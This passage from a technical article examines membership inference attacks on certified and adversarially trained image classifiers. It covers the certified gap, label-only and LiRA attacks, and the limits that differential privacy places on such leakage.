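The clean gap greatly understates the risk on Yale Face, where the certified gap is a much better guide. This is partly because these attacks use perturbed images or verified bounds, which Li, Li and Ribeiro did not consider. When the attacks use only the confidence on original images, the ratio to the clean gap is between 1.2 and 1.9 for all twelve certified networks, and below 1.5 for five of them.

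The rule also fails for the ordinary Yale Face network, whose advantage of 11.7 points is nearly seven times its clean gap of 1.75 points. The ratio is imprecise because the clean gap is based on nine misclassified test images, but the example still shows that a network with almost no clean gap can reveal membership.

### What the attacker needs to know

To compute verified confidence, an attacker needs the network's weights, the perturbation radius and the verification method. Song and colleagues assume the attacker has all three, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A company that offers a classifier only through an online service might object that outsiders never see the weights.

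An attacker can get around this obstacle in several ways. If the service reports whether each prediction is certified, as a user would want, the attacker can apply the guessing rule directly. Under randomised smoothing, anyone who can query the base classifier can estimate the certificate by classifying many noisy copies of the image and counting the votes for each class.

*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) used this procedure on networks with ordinary training, and compared the average certified radius of members and non-members. This average equals certified accuracy added up over all radii:

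$$\text{average certified radius}=\int_0^\infty\text{certified}_r\,dr.$$

The difference between the two averages is therefore the area under the curve of the certified gap. Members had the larger average in 23 of 24 comparisons (six networks on each of four datasets). For one CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.181 and 0.091, but for another they were almost equal, at 0.1036 and 0.1032.

The same paper describes an attack that needs only predicted labels. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and guesses "member" if this perturbation is large. For the CIFAR-10 network with the clearest difference in certified radius, the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The search used up to 15,000 queries per image, but the attack's performance levelled off after about 2,500.

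These attacks also get around defences that only disguise confidence. MemGuard adds noise to the reported probabilities without changing the predicted label. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced a confidence-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the label-only attack stayed at 0.87. Song and colleagues found that dividing the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities makes confidence attacks on adversarially trained networks less accurate. The division can't affect the guessing rule, because it doesn't change which margins are positive.

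The attacker also does not need to know the exact training radius. Song and colleagues used perturbations of various sizes to attack Yale Face networks that had been adversarially trained with a radius of 8/255. Membership inference worked best with perturbations of 9/255 or 10/255.

### Average risk and individual risk

The certified gap is an average, so it does not show who is at risk. To see what it averages, take a training image and train the network again with a fresh image in its place. The original image is now a new image for this second network. Compare the chance that each network certifies it:

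$$P(\text{certified}\mid\text{image in training set})-P(\text{certified}\mid\text{image replaced}).$$

If the training and test images come from the same distribution, the average of this difference over training images equals the expected certified gap. A gap of 31 points could mean that joining the training set raises every image's chance of a certificate by 31 points. It could also mean that 31% of images get a certificate only if they are in the training set, and the rest are unaffected. Members would be far easier to identify in the second case, at least for those 31%.

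The certified gap is an average, so it can hardly change even when a few images are completely exposed as members of the training set. If 50 of 50,000 training images would not be certified had they been left out of training, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the gap.

Song and colleagues studied how individual training images influence an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In each of six runs, they removed ten training images and retrained the network. Its confidence on the removed images changed more than an ordinary network's did. This supports their explanation that robust training magnifies the influence of each training image because the network has to fit a whole region around it.

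Privacy researchers now usually measure how many training-set members an attacker can identify while mislabelling very few non-members as members. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also fits legal standards, such as the "reasonably likely" test for singling people out under European data protection law. According to *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), most attacks do poorly on this measure.

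The certificate alone is not a useful test of training-set membership. On Yale Face, treating every certified image as a member would misclassify 37% of non-members for the IBP network. Raising the confidence threshold reduces these errors, but it can leave only easy images, which the network would classify confidently whether or not they were in the training set.

In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Xiao Li, Qiongxiu Li and colleagues (2022) tested a simple confidence attack on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. The attack was 75.6% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members, but with the threshold set to accuse 0.1% of non-members, it identified only 0.08% of members, slightly worse than chance.

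The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, avoids this problem by calibrating its test to each image. It trains many shadow networks on random halves of the data, so that about half of them are trained on any given image. For each image, it fits one normal distribution to the confidence of the networks trained on it and another to the confidence of the rest, then checks which distribution better fits the target network's confidence. With 127 shadow networks, LiRA identified 25.7% of members at the same false-positive rate. Its accuracy in the balanced game was only slightly higher, at 80.3%.

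### Stronger attacks on robust networks

Xiao Li and colleagues also applied LiRA to adversarially trained networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with the clean gap in percentage points. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, so that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Clean gap | Members identified at 0.1% false accusations | LiRA accuracy, balanced game |
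|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 63.3 |
| PGD | 38.8 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 78.8 |
| TRADES | 45.2 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 77.2 |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 74.9 |
| PGD with AWP | 45.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 72.1 |

Every adversarially trained network leaks more about which images were in its training set than the ordinary network does. Among the adversarially trained networks, the least robust leaks the most, so greater robustness on new images doesn't have to reduce privacy. Song and colleagues found that training with a larger radius increased leakage, and Xiao Li and colleagues found broadly the same. Their findings are compatible with the comparison above because a larger radius makes the training images harder to fit robustly, while adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improves how well robustness carries over to new images.

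Xiao Li and colleagues conclude that leakage depends much less on the clean gap than earlier studies suggested. They correlate the two across networks trained with different types of augmentation, and for CIFAR-10 the correlation is 0.22 with LiRA and 0.71 with a simple confidence attack. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks they list, with eight types of augmentation, all have clean gaps between 6.7 and 7.4 points, too narrow a range to show much of a relationship. The five networks in the table above rank in the same order by leakage as by clean gap.

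They did not test certified training, and the evidence for certified networks still appears to come from the threshold attacks of Song and colleagues. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, states that privacy leakage increases with robustness for certified defences too, but this did not hold for the Fashion-MNIST networks. LiRA could use the worst-case margin instead of confidence, and bound propagation computes this margin quickly. Most of the computation would go into training a hundred or more certified networks.

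Such an experiment would need to account for recent criticism of LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA loses much of its advantage when training limits overfitting, and that far fewer of its accusations are correct when members are rare. The small group of images it flags as most vulnerable also varies between runs, although its overall ranking of images remains informative. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that drawing all the shadow training sets from one fixed pool of data inflates the estimated risk, and that pooling scores from many people does not give each person the same rate of false accusations.

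### The limit from differential privacy

Failed attacks don't prove that a network is private, since a better attack may succeed. Differential privacy provides a guarantee against every attack. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon_p,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $B$ of possible outcomes,

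$$P[M(S)\in B]\le e^{\epsilon_p}P[M(S')\in B]+\delta.$$

The privacy parameter, written $\epsilon_p$ here to distinguish it from the perturbation radius, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

The definition limits the expected certified gap. Let $a$ be the expected certified accuracy on the training set and $b$ that on the test set. Replacing a training image with a fresh one turns it into a new image, so its average chance of a certificate changes from $a$ to $b$. Taking $B$ to be all networks that the verifier certifies at this image gives

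$$a\le e^{\epsilon_p}b+\delta.$$

Taking $B$ to be all the other networks, and swapping the roles of the two datasets, gives

$$1-b\le e^{\epsilon_p}(1-a)+\delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities and solving for $a-b$ yields

$$\text{expected certified gap}\le\frac{e^{\epsilon_p}-1+2\delta}{e^{\epsilon_p}+1}.$$

By the guessing rule, the average accuracy of the certificate attack is at most 50% plus half of this limit. This maximum also applies to any other attack on the trained network. The table gives values for $\delta=0$.

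| Privacy parameter $\epsilon_p$ | Largest expected certified gap (points) | Highest attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 46.2 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 76.2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 96.4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.93 | 99.97% |

At $\epsilon_p=1$ the guarantee meaningfully limits the gap, but still allows one larger than the 31 points of Prach and Lampert's network. At $\epsilon_p=8$ it allows almost any gap, although the noise added in private training may still narrow the gap in practice.

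Knowing the test accuracy tightens the limit. If a private network with $\epsilon_p=1$ certifies 62% of new images, then by the second inequality it can certify at most 86% of its training images, a gap of 24 points.

The inequalities also work in reverse, as a test of privacy claims. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) credits Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea with the idea of using membership attacks to find lower bounds on the privacy parameter. The IBP network for Yale Face fails to certify 63.2% of test images and 10.4% of training images. If these were the expected rates, the second inequality would require $\epsilon_p$ to be at least $\ln(63.2/10.4)$, or 1.8. Results from one network give only an estimate of the expected rates, so a proper audit would need many training runs or an allowance for sampling error.

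The guarantee covers one record at a time. Yale Face has 50 training photographs of each person, and replacing all of them takes 50 steps. A parameter of 1 per photograph therefore becomes 50 per person, which gives no useful protection.

### Combining privacy with certificates

Private training usually limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, strong noise of this kind reduced leakage but also significantly reduced the network's accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training adds no such noise, but He, Fu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* that it is still differentially private, though less so as training becomes more robust. Their argument relies on the randomness from sampling small batches of images, which they model with a Laplace distribution because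 histograms of the gradient noise resemble one. A histogram can't establish how the noise behaves for every possible pair of datasets, so this is a weaker basis for a guarantee than adding noise from a known distribution.

A certificate based on differential privacy does not make the training data private. An early method related to randomised smoothing adds noise inside the network and uses the mathematics of differential privacy to limit the effect of changing a few pixels. This protects the prediction against changes to the input, not to the training set. Song and colleagues attacked such a network, trained on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, and inferred membership correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary network.

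*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certificates to protect the person who submits a query. A prediction that is the same for every input within the certified radius doesn't reveal which of those inputs the person submitted. The paper describes this as complementary to differentially private training, which protects the training records.

It is less clear how much certified accuracy a network can keep under private training. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites two studies in which aspects of private training made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and a later one showing that private networks can also be robust. He and colleagues cite algorithms by Phan and colleagues with theoretical guarantees of both privacy and robustness. To compare such methods, researchers would need the privacy parameter and the certified accuracy on both the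 training and test sets, since a private network can have a small certified gap just because it certifies very few points.

Sosnin and colleagues apply bound propagation to training itself. They follow a box of possible weights through every training step, whereas ordinary certification follows a box of possible inputs through the network. The final box contains all the weights that training could have produced if someone had changed a limited number of training records. If the prediction for an input is the same throughout the box, none of those changes could have affected that prediction. They use this to make individual predictions private with less noise, because hiding a record's influence takes less noise when that record cannot change the prediction.
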